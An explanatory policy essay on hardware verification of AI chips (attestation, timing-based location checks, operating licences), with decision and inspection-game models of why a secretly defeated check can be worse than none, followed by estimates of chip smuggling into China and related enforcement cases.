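# When a secretly broken check on AI chips is worse than no check

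## What chip attestation proves and how it can fail in secret

AI chips are specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The leading developers use clusters of 100,000 or more, and only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced kinds. Chips also have to be made, sold and installed, so they are easier to control than data and algorithms, which can be copied freely. Governments that want some control over AI development have therefore taken an interest in chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China, but some still get there. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that US officials have no reliable way to tell who holds a chip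 once it has left its exporter.

One proposal is to build chips that report facts about themselves, such as where they are or what software they run. A *check* is any mechanism, on the chip or around it, whose reports other people rely on. A government that trusts a check may relax its other precautions. If a rival has secretly defeated the check, that government might end up worse off than with no check. How likely this is depends partly on politics, but first on what the reports can prove.

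Governments would use such reports in two settings. The first is export control, where the exporter's government wants to detect *diversion*, the movement of chips to a place or user it has not approved. The second is an agreement between rival states, such as one of the proposed deals to pause AI development, in which each side wants proof that the other is complying. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) treats the first as a near-term application and the second as a later one. The opponent in export control is usually a smuggler with a shell company, perhaps helped by a state, while the opponent in an agreement between rivals is a state with its own semiconductor laboratories and unlimited time alone with the hardware.

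### Attestation

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. It rests on pairs of matched numbers called keys. The private key makes signatures; the public key lets anyone test a signature but not make one. In outline the process runs like this:

1. At the factory, the maker fixes a unique private key in the chip. The maker also issues a certificate, its own signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
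2. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that carries the maker's signature. It records a measurement of what it loaded, a short string of digits that comes out different if the software differs at all.
3. The verifier, whoever wants the facts, sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together and sends them back. The random number stops an old answer from passing as a new one.
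5. The verifier tests the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

Versions of chip attestation are in everyday commercial use. Google uses one to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that tests customers' GPUs using Nvidia's own attestation server and reference lists. The verifier therefore depends on Nvidia for the key, the certificate, the approved values and the server that compares them. An American export official may not mind this dependence, but a Chinese official verifying an American promise would. For that reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want any device meant for use between states to have a fully open design and a supply chain that all parties can monitor.

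A valid signature proves only that something holding a certified key signed these values after receiving this random number. To conclude that this chip is running this software, the verifier must also assume that the key never left the chip and that the measuring circuit worked as designed. Both assumptions depend on physical engineering and the integrity of the factory, not on cryptography. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly makes it a condition of success for location checks that the chips' owners cannot read the private keys inside them.

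Chip makers developed most attestation technology to protect a customer's data from outsiders, such as other tenants of the same cloud, and the chip's owner had good reason to want it to work. In governance, the owner is the one with a motive to cheat. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access can forge attestation on commercial chips, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, assume that keys stored on AI chips can be extracted.

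### Location verification

A signed report carries no trustworthy information about place. *Location verification* adds some by timing the reply. A server at a known spot, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light. If the round trip took time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

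$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 750 km away. That rules out all of mainland China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit grows to 6,000 km, which includes Beijing. The chip could be there, or it could be across the street on a congested connection, so a slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst whenever the timing cannot exclude a forbidden location.

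Real networks make the estimate rougher. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take the direct route, so the true distance is normally well inside the bound. Using several landmarks narrows the region, and methods for turning delays into distances are well studied. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to be useful for export control. Sites near a border remain difficult because an uncertainty of a few hundred kilometres can cover two countries.

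### Operating licences

An *operating licence* lets a chip run normally until its permission runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe three components. The licence is a short message, signed by a regulator or the manufacturer, that allows a specific chip a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation done. When the allowance is used up, a throttle shuts the chip down or slows it until a new licence arrives; in one proposed scheme, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter, so it can reject forged licences. It also rejects licences that were issued for other chips or have already been used.

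People would rely on a throttle that disables unlicensed chips much as they would rely on a report from the chip. An official who stops renewing a smuggled chip's licence will conclude that the chip is idle, although no signal comes back to confirm it. If the throttle has failed, the chip will keep computing while the official's files list it as inactive.

### What a clean report leaves out

Even when every part works, the reports are silent on several things a government would like to know.

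The largest gap is that a location ping carries no information about what the chip is doing, though CNAS counts this as an advantage because it protects the owner's privacy. The ping also doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Shenzhen can rent time on GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the pings will correctly place those GPUs in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on this kind of remote access in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence when they know that chips are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. To show that they had no such knowledge, exporters must keep records of how the data centre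 vets its customers, which a location ping can't provide.

Attestation can show which program a chip loaded, but this is only limited evidence of what the program was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A developer could in principle also prove which data went into a model. But much the same training code produces a customer-service assistant or a military planning tool, so a signed record of that code does not show which one was built.

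Some chips never report. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could disclose some of its clusters and conceal others, and that the stock of chips with no attestation mechanism grows with every month of delay. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A missing report is also hard to interpret, because some honest developers keep their data centres off the internet for security, and their chips would fail to report just as diverted chips do.

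Last, the scheme covers only chips whose makers take part. Ansari cites one author who puts China's chip manufacturing generations behind in key segments and another who finds some Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Either way, a state could present a fully attested set of American-designed chips while running a second set that it made itself. The reports from the first set would be accurate but would not cover the second.

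### Four states of a check

Even a working check has these gaps. A check can also fail, and the effect of a failure depends on whether the people who rely on the check know about it. That gives four states.

| State | Does the check work? | What its users believe |
|---|---|---|
| No check | There is none | They must find out by other means |
| Working | Yes | It works |
| Openly broken | No | It does not work |
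| Secretly broken | No | It works |

"No check" is the *baseline*: what the same parties would have done had the check never existed. It does not mean ignorance. BIS already draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. An openly broken check puts its users back near the baseline, short of the money they spent and perhaps out of practice, but aware of their position. (A working check that nobody believes is also possible. It changes no decisions, so it amounts to no check.)

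A check can work against some adversaries while being secretly broken by others. For example, a location check that a national laboratory has learned to defeat may go on catching ordinary smugglers for years. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification that separates covert adversaries, who will spend heavily to defeat a mechanism but want to avoid getting caught, from open adversaries, who do not care whether they are caught. Secretly broken checks are the work of covert adversaries, because open ones leave a check that is visibly broken. A state that has signed an agreement and wants its rival to keep honouring it has every reason to be covert.

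The verifier can't tell a successful forgery from a genuine report because the last step of attestation only checks whether the signature matches the certificate and whether the measurement is on the approved list. Such a forgery passes both checks, so its false "all clear" looks the same as a true one and leaves the verifier nothing else to examine. Many other failures are noticeable, such as a dead chip that stops responding or a slow link that causes a suspicious delay, and these can prompt the verifier to ask questions.

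Some invented numbers make the consequence clearer. Say an official thinks it 70% likely that the other side is complying, 20% likely that it is cheating while the check works, and 10% likely that it is cheating and has secretly broken the check. Assume that a working check always catches a cheat. Then a clean report eliminates the middle possibility, and the other two keep their proportions of 70 to 10. The official should now put cheating at 12.5%, down from 30%, which is a real gain. But the probability of a secretly broken check has gone *up*, from 10% to 12.5%. The second clean report changes nothing, and neither does the thousandth, because both remaining explanations predict it equally well. (A forger might slip eventually, so in practice a long record is worth a little more than this.)

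Evidence that distinguishes a working check from a secretly broken one has to come from outside the check's reports. One way to get it is to design chips so that tampering leaves marks, though these expose a broken check only if someone inspects the chip. Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspection, that this standard, called tamper-evidence, is the right one when the opponent is a state, and that governments don't need chips that are impossible to tamper with. CNAS thinks tamper-evidence could be enough wherever officials can occasionally inspect the hardware.

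### How mature the mechanisms are in 2026

Ansari grades each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering, with no fundamental research needed. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept. These are the grades for the mechanisms above, with physical inspection for comparison:

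| Mechanism | Grade |
|---|---|
| Location verification in software | Near-term |
| Location verification in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Remote attestation able to resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of what a workload is | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
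| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

Location verification and remote attestation each appear twice, and each time the version meant to withstand a serious attacker gets the lower grade. Governments will therefore have the weaker versions first, probably for years. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the technology. Ansari cites the same work as estimating that the improved chips would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

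Ansari notes that the grades are one person's reading of the published literature, and that classified or proprietary work may be further along. O'Gara and colleagues reached a similar view from an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Their open questions include how to stop owners from reading a chip's keys, how accurate location estimates can be near countries under export controls, and how to run the protocol for millions of chips. They call research on AI chip licensing "nascent". Both works draw on the same small set of earlier proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

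Location verification has moved furthest since then. IAPS judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap, at under $1 million over several years for a few dozen landmarks. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had built this feature, to appear first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations. The service is now on general sale and is mostly voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol if they want official partner status, but that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who runs the software.

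Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways of locating exported chips, and Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, described the results to Tavenner. Only physical inspection and timed pings met all four criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still said pings have "serious limitations" and wanted to keep inspections as a supplement.

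The chip industry's position on whether tracking is feasible is unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Even if he is right, this shows only that Nvidia can make its chips respond to a ping. For rival states, the harder problem is ensuring the response can be trusted when a government laboratory has physical possession of the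 chip. The state of the art is a design by Petrie and colleagues for a sealed enclosure that wipes the signing key when it senses intrusion. They concede that early versions may have to compromise on security, and Ansari reports that as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against a physical attack.

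## The case that a secretly broken check is worse than none

A check is useful only if somebody acts on it. A government that gets a clean report approves a chip sale it would otherwise have refused, or stays in an agreement it would otherwise have left. If a rival can secretly produce clean reports at will, these decisions benefit the rival, and the government drops precautions it would have kept if it had no check. The *reliance effect* is any precaution a government drops, or risk it takes, because it trusts a check.

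An instrument that fails at random will make some of its errors when nothing depends on them, but a rival that controls a check's reports needs to falsify them only when it is cheating. The errors therefore all occur when an accurate report would have mattered.

Two warnings in the literature on AI come close to this argument, though neither makes it in full. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) weighs the risks of joint research between rivals such as the United States and China. If the two sides develop a verification mechanism together, one could insert a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that would let it feign compliance wherever the mechanism was later used. Such a flaw would be much harder to hide in some mechanisms than in others. The paper proposes developing the whole system in the open and paying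 large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a way for a check to become secretly broken, but they consider the danger manageable. They rank verification research among the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, partly because joint development would build mutual trust in the result and make states more likely to use it. That trust is a real benefit, but a backdoor would exploit it.

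The other warning is from Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power and has cautioned against premature confidence in hardware mechanisms. Someone can accept this advice and still want to build the mechanisms. The stronger claim, that a secretly broken check is worse than none, also depends on a quantitative claim that misplaced confidence can do more harm than the check does good.

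It would matter little if secret breaks were nearly impossible, but O'Gara and colleagues count protection against state-level tampering among the open challenges.

### A decision model

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. A government must choose whether to keep a precaution ("restrict") or drop it ("relax"). Its payoffs depend on what the rival is doing:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
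|---|---|---|
| Government restricts | 0 | 0 |
| Government relaxes | +10 | −90 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival cheats. On average, relaxing pays

$$10(1-p) - 90p = 10 - 100p$$

which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. Suppose the government puts *p* at 30%. Relaxing would then pay −20 on average, so without a check the government restricts and gets 0. That is the baseline.

Now suppose the government has a check that catches 95% of cheating and never raises a false alarm. Over 1,000 occasions, the rival complies on 700 and cheats on 300. The check raises the alarm on 285 occasions, and the government restricts. The other 715 reports are clean, but the rival cheated in 15 of those cases, about 2%. That is well under the 10% threshold, so the government is right to relax whenever a report is clean. It gains 10 on 700 occasions and loses 90 on 15, an average of +5.65 per occasion.

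If a rival has secretly broken the check, all 1,000 reports are clean. The government relaxes every time, gaining 10 on 700 occasions and losing 90 on the other 300. It averages −20, which is worse than it would have done with no check.

What matters, then, is how likely a secret break is. Call that chance *q*. A government that trusts its clean reports comes out ahead only if

$$5.65(1-q) - 20q > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < \frac{5.65}{25.65} \approx 22\%$$

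In terms of time, the same condition means the check has to work for about three and a half years for every year it is secretly broken. If a break typically goes unnoticed for three years, the check has to work for more than ten years on average between breaks.

False alarms hardly affect this. If the check wrongly accused a complying rival 5% of the time, the working value would drop to +5.30 and the break-even chance to 21%. Improving the catch rate doesn't do much either. Even a check that never missed a cheat while it worked would be worth having only if the chance of a secret break were below 26%. Past a certain point, working to make the check harder to subvert would do more good than working to catch more ordinary cheats.

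In the model, a broken check can hurt the government only by changing its decision, so harm is possible only when *p* is between 10% and about 69%. Below 10%, the government would have relaxed restrictions even without a check. Above about 69%, even a clean report from a check it believes to be 95% reliable leaves the chance of cheating above 10%, so it keeps restricting.

Within that range, the more the government suspects its rival, the smaller the chance of a secret break it can afford:

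| Chance that the rival cheats | Average payoff, working check | Average payoff, secretly broken check | Break-even chance of a secret break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +7.8 | −5 | 61% |
| 20% | +7.1 | −10 | 42% |
| 30% | +5.65 | −20 | 22% |
| 50% | +2.75 | −40 | 6% |
| 60% | +1.3 | −50 | 2.5% |

This is awkward for anyone who wants to use checks between enemies. A fairly insecure check is still worth using if the rival probably complies. But if the rival cheats more often than not, the check has to be almost impossible to break in secret, and such a rival is presumably also the one trying hardest to break it.

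The better a check's reputation, the wider the range of starting estimates of cheating at which a secret break does damage. If the government believed that its check caught only half of all cheating, a clean report at *p* = 30% would lower its estimate to only about 18%. It would keep restricting, so the check would be useless but harmless. If it believed the check caught 99%, it would relax after a clean report even if it had started out thinking cheating 90% likely. The damage is largest near the top of the range, where the government relaxes towards a rival that is very probably cheating.

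### Why free information should not hurt, and when it can

An obvious objection is that a government can ignore its check, so having one cannot leave it worse off. For a single decision-maker, this is a theorem. L. J. Savage in 1954 and I. J. Good in 1967 each showed that the expected value of free information is never negative. Graves (1989) explains in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that the decision-maker must update by conditionalization, which means revising the probability of each belief to what it was beforehand on the supposition that the new evidence was true.

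The proof is short. Let the possible acts be $A_j$ and the possible results of an observation $e_k$. Then

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_j E[U(A_j)\mid e_k] \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k P(e_k)\,E[U(A_j)\mid e_k] = \max_j E[U(A_j)]$$

The left side is the average value of waiting for the result and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Someone who has seen the result can still choose the act they would have chosen without it, so waiting can't do worse on average. It does strictly better if there is any chance that the result will change the choice.

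In the model, the protection works as follows. Suppose the government knows the true chance *q* that its check is secretly broken. After a clean report it should put the chance of cheating at

$$\frac{0.3\,(0.05 + 0.95q)}{0.7 + 0.3\,(0.05 + 0.95q)}$$

This reaches 10%, the point where relaxing stops paying, at exactly the same *q* of about 22%. Above that figure a well-informed government stops acting on clean reports and restricts every time, as it would have done with no check. Compare it with a government that simply trusts the check:

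| Actual chance that the check is secretly broken | Payoff if the government simply trusts the check | Payoff if the government judges the chance correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5.65 | +5.65 |
| 10% | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −4.6 | 0 |
| 100% | −20 | 0 |

The right-hand column never goes below zero, so a secretly broken check can be worse than none only for a government that has misjudged it.

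The theorem measures gains by the decision-maker's own probabilities, so it does not guarantee a real gain. If a government puts the chance of a break at 2% when it is really 40%, it can reason correctly from its own estimate and expect to gain about 5.1 from relying on the check, but its real average is −4.6. The proof does not ensure that anyone's estimate of a check's reliability is accurate, and a run of clean reports will not correct a bad estimate.

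Graves used a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to extend the result to people whose evidence leaves them uncertain. So a government can be quite unsure about its check and still be protected, as long as its uncertainty is about the right size. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and re-examines the proof's assumptions.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about verifying limits on AI, argues that evidence only narrows the range of estimates a government can choose from and that politics settles the rest. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements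 about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' findings. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

The two sides in the same dispute also argued about whether a country could hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the explosion. This could work, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same kind of argument over limits on AI training, about how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect and with what probability.

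This evidence only partly supports the case against trusting checks. It gives good reason to think that official estimates of reliability will often be wrong, but not that they will usually err towards trust, since opponents of an agreement have a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk of evasion. In the model, a government that wrongly trusts a dead check loses 20, while one that wrongly distrusts a sound check forgoes only 5.65, but the second mistake might happen more often.

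The theorem also assumes that making the observation does not affect the thing observed. That is reasonable when someone looks up a weather forecast, but not when the thing observed is a rival government, which can see that its opponent has installed a check and act on what it knows about that check.

### When the rival responds

The model so far assumes a fixed 30% chance of cheating. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, treats cheating as a choice. He analysed arms agreements with imperfect verification and worked out how changes in the ability to verify alter both the likelihood of cheating and countries' use of their verification technology. One of his several paradoxical results is that the better the technology is, the less often a country will use it.

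A simple inspection game shows how that can happen. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces such games to work in the early 1960s on monitoring arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect and the other side decides whether to cheat. The other side would always cheat if the inspector never inspected, and would never cheat if the inspector always did, which would make the inspections a waste. In equilibrium, the inspector typically inspects with some probability and the other side cheats with some probability, so neither can predict what the other will do.

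In an illustrative example, the rival gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 4 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. It is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of detection is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. An inspector whose visits uncover cheating half the time has to visit on 40% of occasions to reach 20%. If the visits uncover cheating 95% of the time, the inspector needs to visit on only about 21% of occasions. The inspector therefore uses the better method less often, as in Wittman's result.

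Suppose the rival secretly degrades the better method so that it works only half the time. The inspector doesn't know and keeps visiting on 21% of occasions. The rival's real chance of detection is now about 10.5%, and its average payoff from cheating is about +0.47, so a rival that was indifferent now does better by cheating every time. A secret break of any size opens a gap between the real chance of detection, which determines the rival's choice, and the chance the inspector believes in, which determines the inspector's effort.

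In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) calls the error of leaving the rival's response out of the calculation "myopic thinking". In his model, an observer sees an imperfect indicator and decides whether to accuse, and an inspectee decides whether to cheat. The observer does not know how strongly the inspectee is tempted, but both sides know how good the indicator is. In one example, the observer switches to an indicator that flags 76% of violations instead of 30%, and wrongly flags 10% of innocent behaviour instead of 20%. The inspectee knows about the improvement, and the chance that it cheats falls from 53% to 12%.

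When the old indicator reads "innocent", the observer should still put the chance of a violation at 50%, compared with 3.4% for the new one. Most of that difference comes from the observer's expectation that the new indicator will deter the inspectee from committing a violation.

Both sides know the indicator's quality in O'Neill's example, but it is easy to extend it to a secret break. Suppose that the inspectee alone has arranged for the new indicator always to read "innocent". At O'Neill's equilibrium the observer never accuses on that reading, so cheating carries no risk. With his payoffs, every inspectee, however weakly tempted, now does better by cheating. The chance of cheating goes to 100%, while the observer goes on putting it at 3.4%. (If the indicator ran many times, the observer might notice that the usual false alarms had stopped. A check that never raises false alarms offers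 no such clue.)

In another of O'Neill's examples, a better indicator slightly raises the chance of cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new indicator's main advantage is that it produces fewer false alarms when the observer is cautious, so the observer becomes more cautious about accusing, and the inspected party anticipates this. Cheating therefore does not have to fall even when a check works and everyone knows it, and anyone who assumes that it will needs to give a reason.

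Whether a check deters cheating also depends on what the rival believes. According to *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, an inspecting country can deter cheating with certainty by announcing its inspection strategy in advance and credibly committing to it. But this works only if the chance that an inspection detects a violation is above a certain threshold. If the rival privately knows that the real chance is below the threshold, the announcement won't deter the rival, but the inspecting country will still think it does.

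*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries to hold back on AI. In one calculation, the deterrent is just strong enough when a country has about a 32% chance of being caught within the relevant window, which makes secretly advancing worth the same as cooperating. That requirement is modest, but the margin is thin, and a country that had quietly cut its chance of detection to 20% would prefer to advance. Once deterrence failed, the check would give little protection, since even at 32% a secret breakout succeeds about 68% of the time.

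### Who knows about the break

The rival's response depends on whether it knows that the check is broken. It knows if it broke the check itself, but not if the check fails because of a flaw that nobody has found or because a smuggler broke it and told no one.

It helps to model how many rivals would change their behaviour because of a check. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) considers a side, Blue, that does not know which of three types its treaty partner is. "Violators" cheat whatever the verification system, "Compliers" never cheat, and "Deterrables" would like to cheat but won't if the chance of detection is high enough. Only Deterrables respond to the check, and in some cases Blue does best not to verify at all.

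Suppose, again for illustration, that the chances are 5% for a Violator, 40% for a Complier and 55% for a Deterrable. If the rival believes the check works, only a Violator cheats, so the chance of cheating is 5%. If the rival knows the check is broken and that the government still trusts it, a Deterrable cheats too, so the chance is 60%. With no check, or with a check that both sides know is broken, I use the original 30%, assuming that fear of discovery by other means restrains some of the Deterrables. The payoffs are the same as before.

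| | The rival believes the check works | The rival knows the check is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **The government believes the check works** | Chance of cheating 5%; government relaxes; average payoff **+5** | Chance of cheating 60%; government relaxes; average payoff **−50** |
| **The government knows the check is broken** | Chance of cheating 5%; government can relax; average payoff **+5** | Chance of cheating 30%; government restricts; average payoff **0** |

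Both cells in the top row are secretly broken checks, one 5 better than the baseline and the other 50 worse. When both sides wrongly believe the check works, it still does some good, because the rival behaves as if it worked. Arguments from deterrence start here. The view that a secretly broken check is worse than none is therefore about the top right-hand cell, where the rival knows the check is broken and the government doesn't.

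That cell is worse than in the first version of the model, where the rival's cheating was fixed at 30% and a secret break gave the government a payoff of −20. Here the payoff is −50 because the rival cheats more when it knows the check is broken. A working check is also worth more once the rival responds to it. Cheating falls to 5%, the check catches 95% of what remains, and the government averages about +9.3. With payoffs of +9.3 and −50, the break-even chance of a break known only to the rival is about 16%, down from 22% in the fixed model.

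The bottom left-hand cell is a bluff. The government knows that its check is broken, but the rival doesn't and still complies, so the government can relax without loss while the bluff holds. If the government is unsure whether the rival has found out, it must weigh +5 against −50 and should relax only if the chance that the rival knows is below one in eleven. Unlike in the top right-hand cell, the government can at least consider whether the rival knows.

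A side that breaks a check benefits a good deal from keeping the break secret. In the bottom right-hand cell, where the break is common knowledge, the rival gains nothing because the government restricts. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) reached a similar result in a model of a weak nation that wants a nuclear bomb and a strong one that watches it through an intelligence system and may attack. The weak nation has a technology that can disrupt the strong nation's signal, and the quality of that technology is common knowledge. A better disrupter lowers the weak nation's payoff, because the strong nation can take its quality into account when it interprets the signal.

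A government can also move from the best cell of the table to the worst without noticing. A chip's design may contain a flaw for years while both sides trust the check and the rival complies. If the rival's engineers then find the flaw, the reports still show no violations and the government keeps the same policy, but its average payoff falls from +5 to −50.

The open development that Bucknall and colleagues recommend is partly a defence against a secretly broken check. If an outside researcher publishes the flaw, both sides know of it and the payoff is 0 until someone repairs it. That is worse than the +5 when neither side knows, but the rival may find the flaw first, which would make the payoff −50. By the same arithmetic as the bluff, publication is the better choice if the chance of that is above one in eleven. The case for publishing is clearer when the rival planted the flaw, because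 the rival knows about it from the start and publication raises the government's payoff from −50 to 0.

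## The case that a flawed check is still better than none

Advocates of location verification compare a flawed check with the current situation, in which officials can see little once a chip has left its exporter. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, concedes that "perfect security may be impossible" but expects a check to make smuggling harder, more expensive and easier to detect. She was then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

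The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, campaigns for the Chip Security Act. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that smuggling is rampant and that BIS lacks the resources to stop it. A companion piece, *The Chip Security Act*, responds to seven objections, on matters such as privacy and feasibility, but none of them is that someone might forge the chips' replies. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, though Congress had yet to pass it.

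The case has four parts: officials see so little now that they have little to lose, breaking a check is expensive, a cheat can't be sure it has escaped notice, and secret breaks are eventually discovered.

### How little officials can see now

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the newest public estimate of smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents moved into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.) The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The median number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many are more powerful than an H100.

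Epoch blended two estimates of the number of diverted chips. For the first, its researchers added up the missing or diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted that total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for cases that nobody had noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied an estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year and added a share for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave a median of about 700,000.

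The export side depends heavily on a guess about how much diversion is detected. Epoch's median is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list, one involving servers made by the American company Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports said Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch's range allows for the possibility that none did. So the estimate is good evidence that smuggling is large, but it doesn't show whether officials are catching most of it or a small part.

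The Action Fund still cites an older figure of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, the median estimate in a working paper by Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, and Tim Fist. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives their range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of their evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s (CNAS, 2025). They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch now estimates that about 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and about 280,000 in 2025. Its dealer-side method borrows from Grunewald and Fist, so its rough agreement with their 2024 estimate is weak confirmation.

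Prosecutors added more detailed allegations in 2026. In March, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over servers sold to Chinese customers. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), they called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers.

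In October, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the buyers allegedly included the Chinese government. In November, the Justice and Commerce Departments said in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration (Department of Justice, 2026).

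Few officials are available to check exported chips in person. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad, asked for funding for 65, and described his resources as "spread too thin" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). These officials cover all controlled goods, not only chips. In the Megaspeed case, BIS opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025 its agents made their *end-use check*, a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right user. By mid-November 2026 the government had announced no charges.

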